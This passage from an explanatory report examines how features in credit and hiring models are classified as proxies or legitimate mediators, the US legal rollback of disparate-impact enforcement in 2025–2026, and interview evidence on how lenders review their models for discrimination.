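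Mavračić warns of "policy drift", in which the written rules and the running system come to differ. Wasif and colleagues' software could cause this drift because it recalculates its scores and updates the sets of features at fixed intervals. If those updates go straight into training, the model will be trained on roles that no policy owner has approved. The lender should treat the updates as proposals for the next review.

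Frequent reviews also weaken privacy. Each recalculation releases another blurred summary of the protected attribute, and several summaries of the same people reveal more than a single summary does. Wasif and colleagues limit the number of recalculations for this reason. A procedure that promises quarterly reviews must stay within that limit.

The engineering association IEEE's standard on algorithmic bias, IEEE 7003-2024, is broader (IEEE, 2025). It covers the choice of validation data, the limits within which a system should operate, and ways to stop users from misreading its output. According to *Landmark AI framework sets new standard for tackling algorithmic bias* (2025), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, an organisation keeps a "bias profile" that records its decisions about bias from the system's design to its retirement. The organisation also identifies who influences the system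 and who is affected by it, documents which data it includes or excludes, and monitors changes in the data.

Such a profile could supply much of the evidence for a policy card. But neither IEEE's nor DLA Piper's description includes a ruling on each feature or a way to challenge one. A lender could keep a thorough profile without deciding whether length of credit history is an acceptable feature.

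### Did anyone try the procedure?

Wasif and colleagues tested the software but not the protocol. They describe their contribution as "enforcement given a declared policy, not deciding the policy", and they report no board meeting, appeal or re-approval.

In the experiments, the software used the ranking to assign roles, labelling the top 60% of features as mediators and the top half of those as proxies. With 20 features, this gives 6 proxies, 6 permitted mediators and 8 unaffected features. The researchers chose these fractions based on performance on validation data held back from training.

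The paper's examples show how much a written reason for each role would help. In the sample results for German Credit, employment is classified as a proxy and number of dependents as unaffected by age. In the worked lending example, employment tenure is classified as a permitted mediator and number of dependents as a proxy. Both roles are defensible for employment, but it is hard to believe that age has no effect on how many dependents people have. A low score in the ranking shows only a weak statistical link in that dataset.

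It did well as enforcement software on its own measure, the flip rate, which is the share of people whose decision changes when the software swaps their real record for the altered one. On German Credit, with a different mix of ages in the training and test data, the flip rate was 0.12%, compared with 6.24% for a simpler version that didn't separate proxies from other mediators. Accuracy was 72.4%, compared with 73.2% for the simpler version. Flip rates also fell on data about heart disease and violent reoffending.

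A model can have a low flip rate and still treat groups very differently, so a board that looks only at flip rates can miss a large gap between groups. In a further test on 60,000 Californian census records, with race as the protected attribute, the software cut the flip rate for predictions of high income from 0.79% to 0.20%. The largest gap between racial groups in the share of people predicted to have a high income was 58 percentage points both before and after.

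Wasif and colleagues also varied the share of German Credit features that the software treated as mediators, including proxies:

| Share of features in M | Accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 73.5% (±1.4) | 0.13% (±0.16) |
| 0.25 | 70.2% (±0.5) | 0.13% (±0.16) |
| 0.33 | 71.9% (±2.3) | 0.00% (±0.00) |
| 0.45 | 71.8% (±0.9) | 0.33% (±0.30) |
| 0.60 | 71.4% (±0.8) | 0.27% (±0.39) |

The figures in brackets are standard deviations across repeated runs. Neither accuracy nor the flip rate rose or fell steadily as mediators were added. Accuracy was highest with the fewest mediators, fell sharply at the next step and then partly recovered. The test set has about 300 people, so a flip rate of 0.33% means one changed decision, and the differences between flip rates are smaller than they look. For comparison, a model that approved everyone would be right 70% of the time, because 70% of the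 applicants in this dataset are good credit risks.

Moving the cut-off from 0.15 to 0.60 increases the number of mediators from 3 to 12, assuming 20 features in all. Despite this large change of policy, accuracy fell by only about 2 points and at most one person in 300 had a different decision. A board can't use these two measures to determine which roles are right, since very different rulings score about equally well. The results are mildly encouraging for anyone who worries that a strict policy will ruin a model, though one small dataset is weak evidence.

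### What the protocol leaves open

The protocol specifies what kinds of people should sit on the board but not who appoints them, so the lender could choose even the representative of affected people. It also sets no voting rule. If the majority decides, a single representative can do little more than record a dissent, as in the invented case. If decisions must be unanimous, any member can block one, so an executive could keep a profitable feature off the proxy list.

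The protocol also sets no deadlines. The applicant in the invented example had an answer within weeks, but a real board could take a year without breaking any of the seven steps. If the board misses a quarterly review, the protocol doesn't suspend the existing roles. It also doesn't define how large a "major" shift in the data must be. A lender could fix much of this with an expiry date on every card and a numerical trigger, such as a rise of 5 percentage points in the share of applicants under 25.

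A person must know about a role to dispute it, but the protocol doesn't require the policy owner to publish the card, only to log it. To dispute the role, the 23-year-old would have needed to know that the lender counted years of credit history and gave points for up to 20 of them.

The applicant's challenge would then go to the same group that approved the role. That group knows the evidence best and can correct a mistake quickly. But it would also be judging its own work, and the protocol provides no second stage. A fairer procedure would let the policy owner respond first and then allow the applicant to go to a reviewer who had no part in the original ruling.

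The protocol's most expensive gap concerns past decisions. Suppose that between January and March the invented lender refused 400 applicants under 25, and that 60 of them would have qualified under version 1.1. The protocol requires the lender to log the new version but doesn't specify whether the lender must contact those 60 people, reconsider their applications or compensate them. Wasif and colleagues recommend a rollback process, which would restore an earlier model but wouldn't reopen anyone's application. The lender can identify the 60 only if it stored each applicant's features and the version of the card in force at the time, so it has to start keeping those records with version 1.0, before anyone has challenged a role.

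## What does the law require of those who assign roles, and is it enforced?

No US federal law requires a lender or employer to convene a board and classify its model's features. Under discrimination law, courts rule on features indirectly, by deciding whether a defendant may keep a practice that someone has sued over. Since April 2025, federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing cases in which nobody intended to discriminate, although people can still bring them under the employment and housing statutes.

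### How a court rules on a feature

The disparate-impact doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The company required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. The Supreme Court found that both requirements disadvantaged Black applicants and that neither was significantly related to doing the job well. It ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. In effect, the Court held that schooling was not a legitimate mediator for those jobs.

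Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a hostile opinion from the Justice Department office that advises federal agencies on the law, describes how a claim now proceeds:

1. The claimant must demonstrate that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
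2. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by demonstrating that an equally effective alternative would reduce the disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

Showing that a workforce is racially imbalanced isn't enough for the first step. In 1989 the Supreme Court rejected a claim against an Alaskan salmon cannery that relied on nonwhite workers' high share of cannery jobs and low share of other jobs. The Court held that the workers had to identify which hiring practice caused the imbalance. It also held that the employer only had to produce some evidence of a justification, and the workers then had to persuade the court that it was inadequate. Congress reversed that second holding in 1991, so the employer should now lose at step two if the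 evidence is evenly balanced.

It's unclear what counts as a "particular practice" when a model combines 200 features. Title VII lets a claimant treat a whole decision process as one practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis. A court that treated the model this way would rule on it as a whole and might never say which features were acceptable.

Suppose a delivery company rejects every applicant with a conviction in the past ten years (the figures here are invented). Under this rule, 90% of applicants from group A pass, compared with 70% from group B. The second rate is 78% of the first, below the four-fifths threshold that federal agencies have long used as a rule of thumb, so the claimant probably has enough for step one.

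The company used to hire drivers without checking their records. It reports that it dismissed 6% of drivers with a conviction in the past ten years because of theft on the job, compared with 2% of other drivers. That is reasonable evidence for step two. But the claimant's expert finds that the rate was 10% for drivers convicted in the past five years and 2% for those with older convictions. A five-year limit would therefore prevent just as much theft, while letting through 95% of group A and 85% of group B. If the company refuses to switch, it should lose at step three.

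The court has then kept the useful part of a feature and removed the rest, roughly as the invented board did when it capped years of credit history. But it acted only because someone sued, and its decision covers only this company and this job. A feature that nobody challenges never gets a ruling, even if it would have fared badly in court.

### What counts as proof of job-relatedness

Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), set standards for this proof in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. Under the Guidelines, a selection procedure with an adverse impact is discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. There are three ways to do so:

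- Criterion-related validity requires data showing that the procedure predicts important parts of work behaviour, like the theft figures above.
- Content validity requires data showing that the procedure represents important parts of the job, as a typing test does for a typist.
- Construct validity requires data showing that the procedure measures a characteristic that matters for the job, such as patience in a carer.

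The employer must also document the study. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 essential items of documentation for criterion-related validity, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. These items include a full description of how the employer measured performance, as well as averages, measures of spread and any statistical adjustments.

This is the closest US employment law has come to the evidence file behind a policy card, but the Guidelines apply to the selection procedure, not to each input. An employer that used a model to score CVs could use a study to show that the score predicts performance without justifying any one feature, including a postcode that improved the score. Content validity would be harder to establish for a postcode, because where someone lives isn't a sample of their work.

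The Guidelines don't require validation of a procedure that has no adverse impact. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that an employer often can't know whether a procedure has an adverse impact without studying its effects on each group, and that nearly every practice has some adverse impact on somebody. Both points seem right, and they also apply to role assignment, which can't start until somebody has checked how each feature differs between groups.

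### A much lower bar

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, later asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether the commission's long-standing approach was constitutional. In an opinion of 9 June 2026, the office said it was not and proposed a narrower reading of each step.

Under this reading, a claimant must give specific facts about causation from the outset. An employer needs only a rational connection between the practice and a valid business purpose. Many common requirements, including background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores, are "presumptively job-related". Any alternative the claimant proposes must work as well as the original practice and cost no more. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer's judgment stands.

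The delivery company would probably win under these rules, even though the data and the claimant's argument would be the same as before. A court would presume that its background check was job-related. The company could then argue that the 2% figure for older convictions rests on a handful of dismissals, which would make the five-year limit debatable.

The office also lists high-school graduation as a presumptively job-related requirement, although the Supreme Court struck down such a requirement in *Griggs*. The opinion treats *Griggs* as a case of probable intentional discrimination, because Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. That history is damning, but the Court accepted the finding that there was no discriminatory intent and said that good intentions would not save the requirements. The office's presumption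 is also hard to reconcile with a statute that requires the employer to "demonstrate" job-relatedness.

But the opinion is advice to an agency. It leaves Title VII unchanged, and workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves, as Zheliabovskii (2026) points out in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, written for the human-resources association SHRM. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, an analysis by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, likewise calls the opinion "not an obituary" for the doctrine.

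The EEOC has gone further and stopped investigating complaints based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green. Its only Democratic appointee, Kalpana Kotagal, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain "inherent biases". An employer may not know that such a tool is biased, and a claim that requires intent is least useful in that case.

In October 2026 the commission voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records. *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) describes the guidance as best practices for employers who screen applicants with any kind of criminal history. It was one of the few federal documents that told employers how to use a particular feature. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has also sent the White House a proposal to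 withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring, very probably the Uniform Guidelines. If they are withdrawn, employers will lose the most detailed federal account of what evidence to keep but will still face private claims under the statute.

### Lending rules that depend on intent

The change in lending goes deeper because it affects what the regulation counts as discrimination. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids creditors to discriminate, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. From 1977 the regulation recognised an "effects test", under which a neutral practice that harmed a protected group could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the creditor could not reasonably meet as well by less harmful means.

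The CFPB removed this test in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule also makes it harder to show that a lender unlawfully discouraged people from applying, and bars for-profit lenders from using race or sex to decide who can join special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

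Regulation B still covers some proxies. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, says in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the new official commentary forbids neutral criteria that act as proxies if a creditor "designed or applied" them to favour or disfavour people because of a protected characteristic. The Office of Legal Counsel takes the same view in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability*, published on 12 June 2026. A creditor would be discriminating intentionally, for example, if it chose a neutral characteristic because it believed that the characteristic correlated with race. The office borrows an example from employment, in which a company targets staff with a certain pension status because it assumes they are older.

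"Proxy" has a narrower meaning in Regulation B than in role assignment. A policy owner can call postcode a proxy because it stands in for race, regardless of why it was included. Under the new rule, using postcode is lawful if the lender included it to predict repayment. This focus on the lender's intent fits awkwardly with machine learning. A model may give weight to postcode because it reveals race and race correlates with repayment in the training data, even though nobody at the lender believed or intended anything about postcode.

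Under the old regulation, the hypothetical 23-year-old with five years of credit history could have argued that a score counting at most five years of history predicted default equally well and harmed young applicants less. She would now have no claim under Regulation B, because her lender used the feature to predict default.

The rule does give lenders one more reason to keep a policy card. When a case depends on intent, a dated explanation of why the lender included a feature is evidence about the lender's motive. That evidence could help the lender, or hurt it if the explanation mentions the race of the people in a postcode.

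Other agencies have also stopped looking for unintended effects. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank supervisor, removed disparate impact from its examination manual in August 2025. OBA's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025) quotes the agency as saying it will assess possible discrimination "only through evidence of disparate treatment". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, made a similar change to its guidance and postponed fair-lending examinations, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

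The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices credit discrimination by companies such as car dealers, followed in August 2026, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* commits the agency to bringing no more disparate-impact claims "in any context". It also abandons a theory, first adopted by a majority of the FTC's commissioners in 2022, that discrimination can be an unfair business practice under the agency's general consumer-protection law. That theory could have applied to discrimination in almost any industry. The FTC will still bring claims of intentional credit discrimination.

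### The case against disparate impact, and the replies

The administration's main argument is that if an employer can lose a lawsuit because its results differ by race, its safest course is to adjust the results until they don't. The Office of Legal Counsel cites New Haven's fire department, which threw out a promotion exam after white firefighters did better on it than others. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was unlawful discrimination, because the department lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The office concludes that unless disparate-impact doctrine is narrow, the government is pressing employers to do what the Constitution forbids the government to do.

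The FTC adds that the doctrine has no natural limit. It quotes the law professor Gail Heriot, who has not had to pay the $10,000 she promised to the favourite charity of anyone who can name a job qualification that has mattered in a real case and has no disparate impact on any group. The FTC also cites Justice Clarence Thomas's complaint that supporters of the doctrine blame an institution for disparities that arose outside it.

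In causal terms, Thomas objects to blaming the decision-maker for indirect effects. The federal position now resembles that of Kilbertus and colleagues' benevolent observer, who objects only to designated proxies. Disparate-impact law is closer to the skeptic's position because it requires a justification, but only after a claimant has shown a disparity.

Heriot's wager is a good argument against treating every disparity as wrongful. It is weaker against a doctrine that includes a defence, because an employer with a good reason for its requirement is supposed to win. The FTC replies that the defence gives little protection in practice and that many employers behave as if it gave none. Data on how often employers with good reasons lose would help test this claim, but the FTC relies mostly on commentators' judgments to support it.

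The incentive argument also creates a problem for the office's own reading of Title VII. The office says that even a race-neutral change counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A lender that dropped postcode to narrow a racial gap might then be discriminating against applicants who lost out. Yet at step three the office allows a court to hold an employer liable for refusing an equally good alternative with a smaller disparity. An employer that adopts the alternative to reduce the disparity has changed its practice because of race. The two positions are perhaps compatible if the only acceptable changes are those that have no downside, but a policy owner would want clearer advice.

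The dispute over lending is mostly about statutory wording. The Office of Legal Counsel points out that the employment statute covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and the housing statute covers those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The Supreme Court has read both phrases as referring to consequences. The credit statute has no such phrase and forbids only discriminating against an applicant "on the basis of" or "because" of a protected status. NCLC replies that Congress expressly modelled the credit law on *Griggs* and amended it several times over 50 years without objecting to the effects test.

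The office's textual argument on credit is respectable, and I would call it the stronger of the office's two opinions if the office's own record didn't weaken it.

In 2018 the office informally advised the CFPB that the credit law could reasonably be read to cover disparate impact. At the time, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this deference in 2024, and the office now says it is looking for the single best reading. The end of deference also helps those who defend the older reading, because a judge who agrees with them need not defer to the CFPB's new one.

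### What courts and states still require

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed one in federal court in Washington in May 2026. It argues that the rule conflicts with the statute, that the bureau allowed only 32 days for comments and answered them inadequately, and that its acting director had no authority to issue the rule. The alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case is pending.

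The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed the second suit on 29 October, in federal court in Massachusetts. They object to all three parts of the rule. Rouzer (2026) sets out their case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, written for NCLC, which helps to represent them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the suit as widening an ongoing legal battle.

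Whatever happens in those cases, a person's options depend on the kind of decision:

| Decision | Federal agencies | Claims that people can still bring |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | EEOC has stopped disparate-impact investigations | Disparate impact under Title VII |
| Mortgages | CFPB and FDIC look only for intentional discrimination | Disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, and under some state laws |
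| Car loans, credit cards, personal loans | CFPB, FDIC and FTC look only for intentional discrimination | Disparate impact under some state laws, or under the federal credit law if a court rejects the CFPB's reading |

The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but NCLC notes that this would not undo the Court's decision. A mortgage lender that stopped testing its features because of the new Regulation B would take a considerable risk.

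Private claims are a poor substitute for agency enforcement, though. Step one requires figures for whole groups, but an applicant sees only their own refusal. An agency can demand the lender's records, whereas an applicant must first persuade a court to let the case proceed. Outside mortgage lending, claimants often have to estimate race from surnames and addresses. In its statement, the FTC criticizes that method as error-prone, and defendants will no doubt quote it.

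Some state laws are more demanding. NCLC says California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York have strong statutes on credit discrimination. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there, and Maryland added protections against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026.

New Jersey has spelled out the disparate-impact doctrine most fully. Its Division on Civil Rights adopted a rule on 15 December 2025 that covers employment, housing, home lending and other areas. The Mortgage Bankers Association, which has more than 2,000 members, sued on 3 September 2026 to block it. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes the rule through the association's complaint, so the following account comes from an opponent.

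State officials have said that the rule covers the use of credit history, criminal history and minimum income requirements, and that its provisions on automated decisions apply to lending. A claimant may rely on national, state or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and need not show that the gap is large or statistically meaningful. In housing and home lending, the business must prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists, whereas Title VII requires the claimant to prove that there is one.

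This last difference strongly affects role assignment, because a lender that must prove there is no better alternative has to search for one before anybody sues and keep a record of the search. It would need to test its model with credit history, without it, with a capped version of it, and with plausible substitutes. If the lender can wait for the claimant to find an alternative, it has less reason to look and may prefer not to know whether one exists.

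The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions, which federal law forbids, and that it violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It points to a provision under which an interest in diversity can by itself justify a challenged practice. The Office of Legal Counsel, however, says that racial diversity can never be a business necessity under Title VII. An employer in New Jersey could therefore have a justification that the state accepts but the federal government regards as evidence of discrimination. No judge had ruled on the association's suit when Romero reported it on 4 September.

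### Does any law require a reason for each feature?

Under Title VII, an employer must justify the particular practice that a claimant has challenged, but only after somebody has shown a disparity. It does not have to explain features that nobody has challenged. Regulation B now requires even less explanation of a model's features, although a lender must still tell refused applicants its reasons for refusing them. New Jersey's rule, if it remains in force, gives mortgage lenders a strong incentive to prepare justifications in advance.

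New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish the results of a yearly independent audit, which compares how often a tool selects people of each sex and race. An employer can publish a large disparity without explaining which features produced it or why the tool uses them.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to requiring a policy card. It treats most systems for hiring, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits as high-risk, and its duties take effect in phases over several years. As adopted, it requires the provider of a high-risk system to examine the system's data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to document the main design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them. Public bodies and lenders that use such systems must also assess the risks to the fundamental rights of the people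 affected.

The choice of features is plainly a design choice, so a provider would struggle to justify leaving it out of the documentation. But the provider could satisfy the law's wording with a general explanation, such as "we selected features that improve accuracy", without saying whether postcode is a legitimate mediator or a proxy. The documentation is also mainly for regulators, so a refused applicant may never see it.

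## How do organisations decide in practice?

US law rarely requires a written reason for each feature, but large US lenders have reviewed the features of their credit models for decades. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) gives the first empirical account of how they do this, based on interviews of up to an hour each with 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators from dozens of organisations.

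The researchers approached more than 100 people, partly through their own contacts. They interviewed nobody from a small lender or a state regulator. People who agree to discuss fair lending probably care about it more than their colleagues do, and some may have left out details that would embarrass their employer. The study is therefore good evidence of what procedures exist and why the people running them think they exist, but it can't show how common each procedure is or how much discrimination it prevents. The interviews also took place before the CFPB changed Regulation B, so they describe programmes built for the old rules.

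### A model's passage through review

Every participant who worked at a lender covered by fair-lending law described a designated fair-lending unit. The units' procedures differed but had much in common.

Lenders usually began by rating a model's risk. Models that approve or price loans got the deepest review because, as one participant put it, "the closer the model is to the consumer, the higher the fair lending risk".

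Reviewers then checked the model's features for protected attributes and obvious proxies, and asked whether each remaining feature was "intuitively related to credit worthiness". This relevance test would probably catch the telephone feature that survey participants called nonsense. Analysts also checked whether any feature was highly correlated with a protected attribute, but this can miss a feature that reveals group membership only in a narrow band, as Sharma's simulation showed.

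A former regulator said that lenders often sorted features into colour-coded lists. Models could not use red features, yellow features needed more analysis, and green features had a clear and defensible relationship to credit. These lists are the closest thing to role assignment in ordinary use. But lenders classify a feature as green because of its connection to credit, so nobody has to decide whether a group difference may pass through it. They could list income as green without discussing why it differs by race. Black and colleagues don't report who approves the lists, how long a classification lasts or whether lenders write down their reasons.

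High-risk models went on to disparate-impact testing. Participants mentioned three kinds of measure:

- The adverse impact ratio, the figure behind the four-fifths rule of thumb, divides one group's approval rate by another's. For the invented lender with the 20-point gap, it is 50% divided by 70%, or 0.71.
- The standardised mean difference is the gap between the groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores.
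- A marginal effect is the difference that group membership makes to the chance of approval, in percentage points.

Federal agencies have preferred versions of the marginal effect that compare applicants with similar creditworthiness, according to *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022). Choosing what counts as similar also assigns roles to features. If the invented lender's analysts compare only applicants with the same income, its gap falls to 10 points, and if they also match postcodes, it falls to 4. An analyst who controls for postcode has decided that it is a legitimate feature, perhaps without noticing.

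One lawyer's institution instead looked up how often borrowers in each group had defaulted, and rated the model as low risk if its predictions did not widen the differences between groups. In Plečko and Bareinboim's terms, this comes close to accepting every pathway, provided that the prediction matches the real outcome. The test also relies on the lender's default records, which cover only the applicants the lender approved.

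Kumar and colleagues explain that, outside mortgages, Regulation B generally barred lenders from asking about an applicant's race, with an exception for voluntary self-testing. Lenders very rarely used the exception, possibly because they feared the data would help people sue them. Most testing therefore relied on estimates of race, which became common after the CFPB published a paper on the method in 2014.

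An engineer told Black and colleagues that credit-model testing mostly covered race and sex, although the law also protects other characteristics, including age. Firms had little interest in working out how to test for the others because regulators seemed satisfied. Such testing would have done little to help the 23-year-old in the invented case, whose complaint was about age.

### Dropping one feature at a time

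When a model failed its disparate-impact test, most lenders looked for a less discriminatory alternative using "drop-one" analysis. They removed a feature, retrained the model, recorded the change in accuracy and in the difference between groups, then put the feature back and tried the next one.

This misses features that can replace each other. Suppose that the invented lender uses both postcode and home value, with these results:

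| Model | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 features | 0.740 | 0.71 |
| Without postcode | 0.739 | 0.72 |
| Without home value | 0.739 | 0.72 |
| Without either | 0.736 | 0.80 |

Dropping only postcode achieves little because the model gets much the same information from home value, and dropping only home value achieves little for the same reason. With 20 features, a drop-one search tries 20 models, and the one in the last row is not among them. Nobody would retrain a model on all of the more than one million possible combinations of features, but a lender can try far more than 20.

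A few lenders developed thousands of candidate models with different designs and chose the one with the smallest disparity among those within 1% or 2% of the best performance. One engineer's firm used adversarial training, in which a second model pushes the first to hide group membership, and found it far more effective than dropping variables one at a time. But many lenders thought that using demographic data anywhere in model development might count as disparate treatment. Others, as a compromise, used such data only to compare finished models. A former regulator said that dropping or changing variables "tends to be as far as companies go".

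If a lender wanted to launch a model despite a disparity, it often prepared a business justification memo for its regulator. The memo described the model, listed its variables, performance and test results, and recorded whether the lender had found a viable alternative and why it had or hadn't adopted that alternative. These details make up much of a policy card. However, the memo justified the model as a whole, and lenders wrote it for examiners, so an applicant would be unlikely to see it.

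Some lenders put more effort into defending their models than into looking for alternatives. One lawyer's firm often skipped statistical testing for models built on ordinary credit data, partly because it wasn't sure what testing would change. An engineer said that many institutions wanted "a credible performance" of searching for alternatives.

### Developers behind a wall

Many lenders kept the people who built a model apart from the people who tested it for discrimination, and let only the testers use demographic data. They did this to keep race out of the model and to make accusations of disparate treatment easier to rebut.

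In some firms, developers could not see the test results. One engineer said they "would just be told to change the model" without learning what was wrong with it. They would then change it and send it back, perhaps several times. This arrangement also divides the knowledge needed for role assignment between developers, who know what a feature records and what might replace it, and testers, who know which groups it affects.

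Participants found the separation between building and testing tolerable for small models but a serious obstacle for large ones. One engineer, who wanted data scientists to consider fairness while building a model, left a job partly because of this separation. Some lenders had begun to let the development team do both. The developers first build the best-performing model, then "draw a line" and test it.

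Another firm gave its developers a tool that estimates disparities without showing anyone's race. The firm limited how often they could run the tool, because someone who ran it 150 times with small changes could learn a lot about the hidden demographic data. Wasif and colleagues' software limits repeated measurements for a similar reason.

| Who | Power | Limit on that power |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Choose features and build the model | Often can't see demographic data or test results |
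| Fair-lending team | Tests the model and recommends changes | Business executives can overrule it |
| Business executives | Decide whether to launch and how much accuracy to give up | Take on the legal risk |
| Federal examiners | Inspect the work and press for corrections | Gave little guidance on methods or thresholds |

The executive comes closest to being a policy owner in this arrangement. An engineer described the fair-lending team as "a legal advisor" whose advice an executive may reject, accepting the legal risk. But the executive approves or rejects whole models, so there may be nobody who is accountable for a particular feature. No participant quoted in the study describes a role for applicants in the decision.

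Fair-lending staff sometimes had to appeal to their colleagues' consciences. One lawyer would ask colleagues whether they would want their grandmothers to know what the firm was doing.

### How much accuracy is too much to lose?

Somebody has to accept the result of a search for alternatives, and participants reported constant arguments about how much accuracy a fairer model could lose. Lenders had no agreed measure of that loss. Some used AUC, some used plain accuracy, and others forecast the dollars they would lose. Another common measure, KS, is the largest gap, at any score, between the share of defaulters and the share of other borrowers who fall below it. If the gap is largest at a score that 70% of defaulters and 20% of other borrowers fall below, KS is 0.5.

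One vendor said that some developers who had a model with a KS of 0.5 would reject alternatives at 0.49 and 0.48, as well as one at 0.4. Another recalled developers arguing that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. If every defaulter is paired with every borrower who repaid, AUC is the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly. A test set with 500 defaulters and 9,500 borrowers who repaid has 4.75 million such pairs, so a change of 0.000001 means about five pairs, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

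The strict developers had a legal argument, because the old Regulation B counted only alternatives that met the lender's business need equally well. But a difference too small to measure reliably is a weak reason to say an alternative works less well.

Two participants also thought the strictness was inconsistent. Models get worse as the economy and the applicants change, and lenders accept some decline before they retrain. One participant mentioned tolerances of 2.5% and 5%, and asked why a loss that doesn't matter to the bank's safety should matter when the purpose is to reduce a disparity. If those percentages are relative to the original KS, the alternative at 0.49 loses 2% and the one at 0.48 loses 4%, so a lender with a 5% tolerance would already accept a loss of either size.

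A developer could reply that decline adds to the initial loss, so a model that starts at 0.48 will soon be worse. Retraining is also expensive, so it is reasonable to tolerate some decline. That justifies counting the cost of an alternative, but not the tolerance of zero that the former regulator had seen at several companies.

Upstart, the lending company that employs Sharma, had a public dispute of this kind. The law firm Relman Colfax monitored its fair-lending work from 2020 to 2024 under an agreement with two advocacy groups. Relman Colfax (2024) found no quantitative evidence that the model's variables were close proxies for protected attributes, so checking each feature alone would not have revealed a problem. But it also found lower approval rates for Black applicants, and an alternative model that reduced the gap and would probably have been viable.

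Upstart updated its model before the monitor, Relman Colfax, had finished an analysis that identified such an alternative. The monitor therefore recommended applying the same methods to current and future versions. According to Protect Borrowers' *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), the company adopted nearly all the monitor's recommendations. American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* (2024) places the remaining impasse within a wider argument about whether fairer models have to be less accurate.

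Some participants wanted the CFPB to settle such arguments by stating how much loss is acceptable. A specific figure would help a fair-lending team that keeps losing these arguments. However, Black and colleagues point out that vague expectations also left the more ambitious lenders room to experiment, which a fixed list of approved methods might have prevented.

### Examiners did more than lawsuits

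Participants said they did this work mainly because of supervision. Financial regulators can regularly inspect a lender's procedures without a complaint or suspicion of wrongdoing. If they find a weakness, they can ask the lender to correct it and begin formal enforcement if it doesn't. The EEOC, by contrast, depends almost entirely on complaints from workers.

A lawyer said that the firm searched for alternatives, and documented its searches, more to avoid "an unpleasant fair lending exam" than out of worry about being sued. The lawyer also said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". Fair-lending staff could also use settlements with other lenders to argue for higher standards.

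Black and colleagues contrast these programmes with practices described in earlier research on firms outside fair-lending law, including a 2020 study in which Michael Madaio and colleagues designed fairness checklists with practitioners. Such firms don't always have a team responsible for discrimination. Their staff struggle to choose metrics and decide which groups to prioritise, often lack demographic data, and depend on winning over colleagues informally. Lenders shared several of these difficulties, but they had a responsible team, a procedure and a way of estimating race. One vendor in Black and colleagues' study saw no regular testing in insurance and expected none unless the law required it.

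This comparison can't isolate the effect of supervision because the studies covered different people and questions, and lenders had other advantages, such as long experience with statistical models and a clear outcome to predict. Even so, the lenders' own explanations for their work are consistent with the comparison. Researchers have also been looking for weaknesses in New York City's Local Law 144 that explain why it has achieved so little, which suggests that a legal duty may not be enough.

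### The bank's other rulebook

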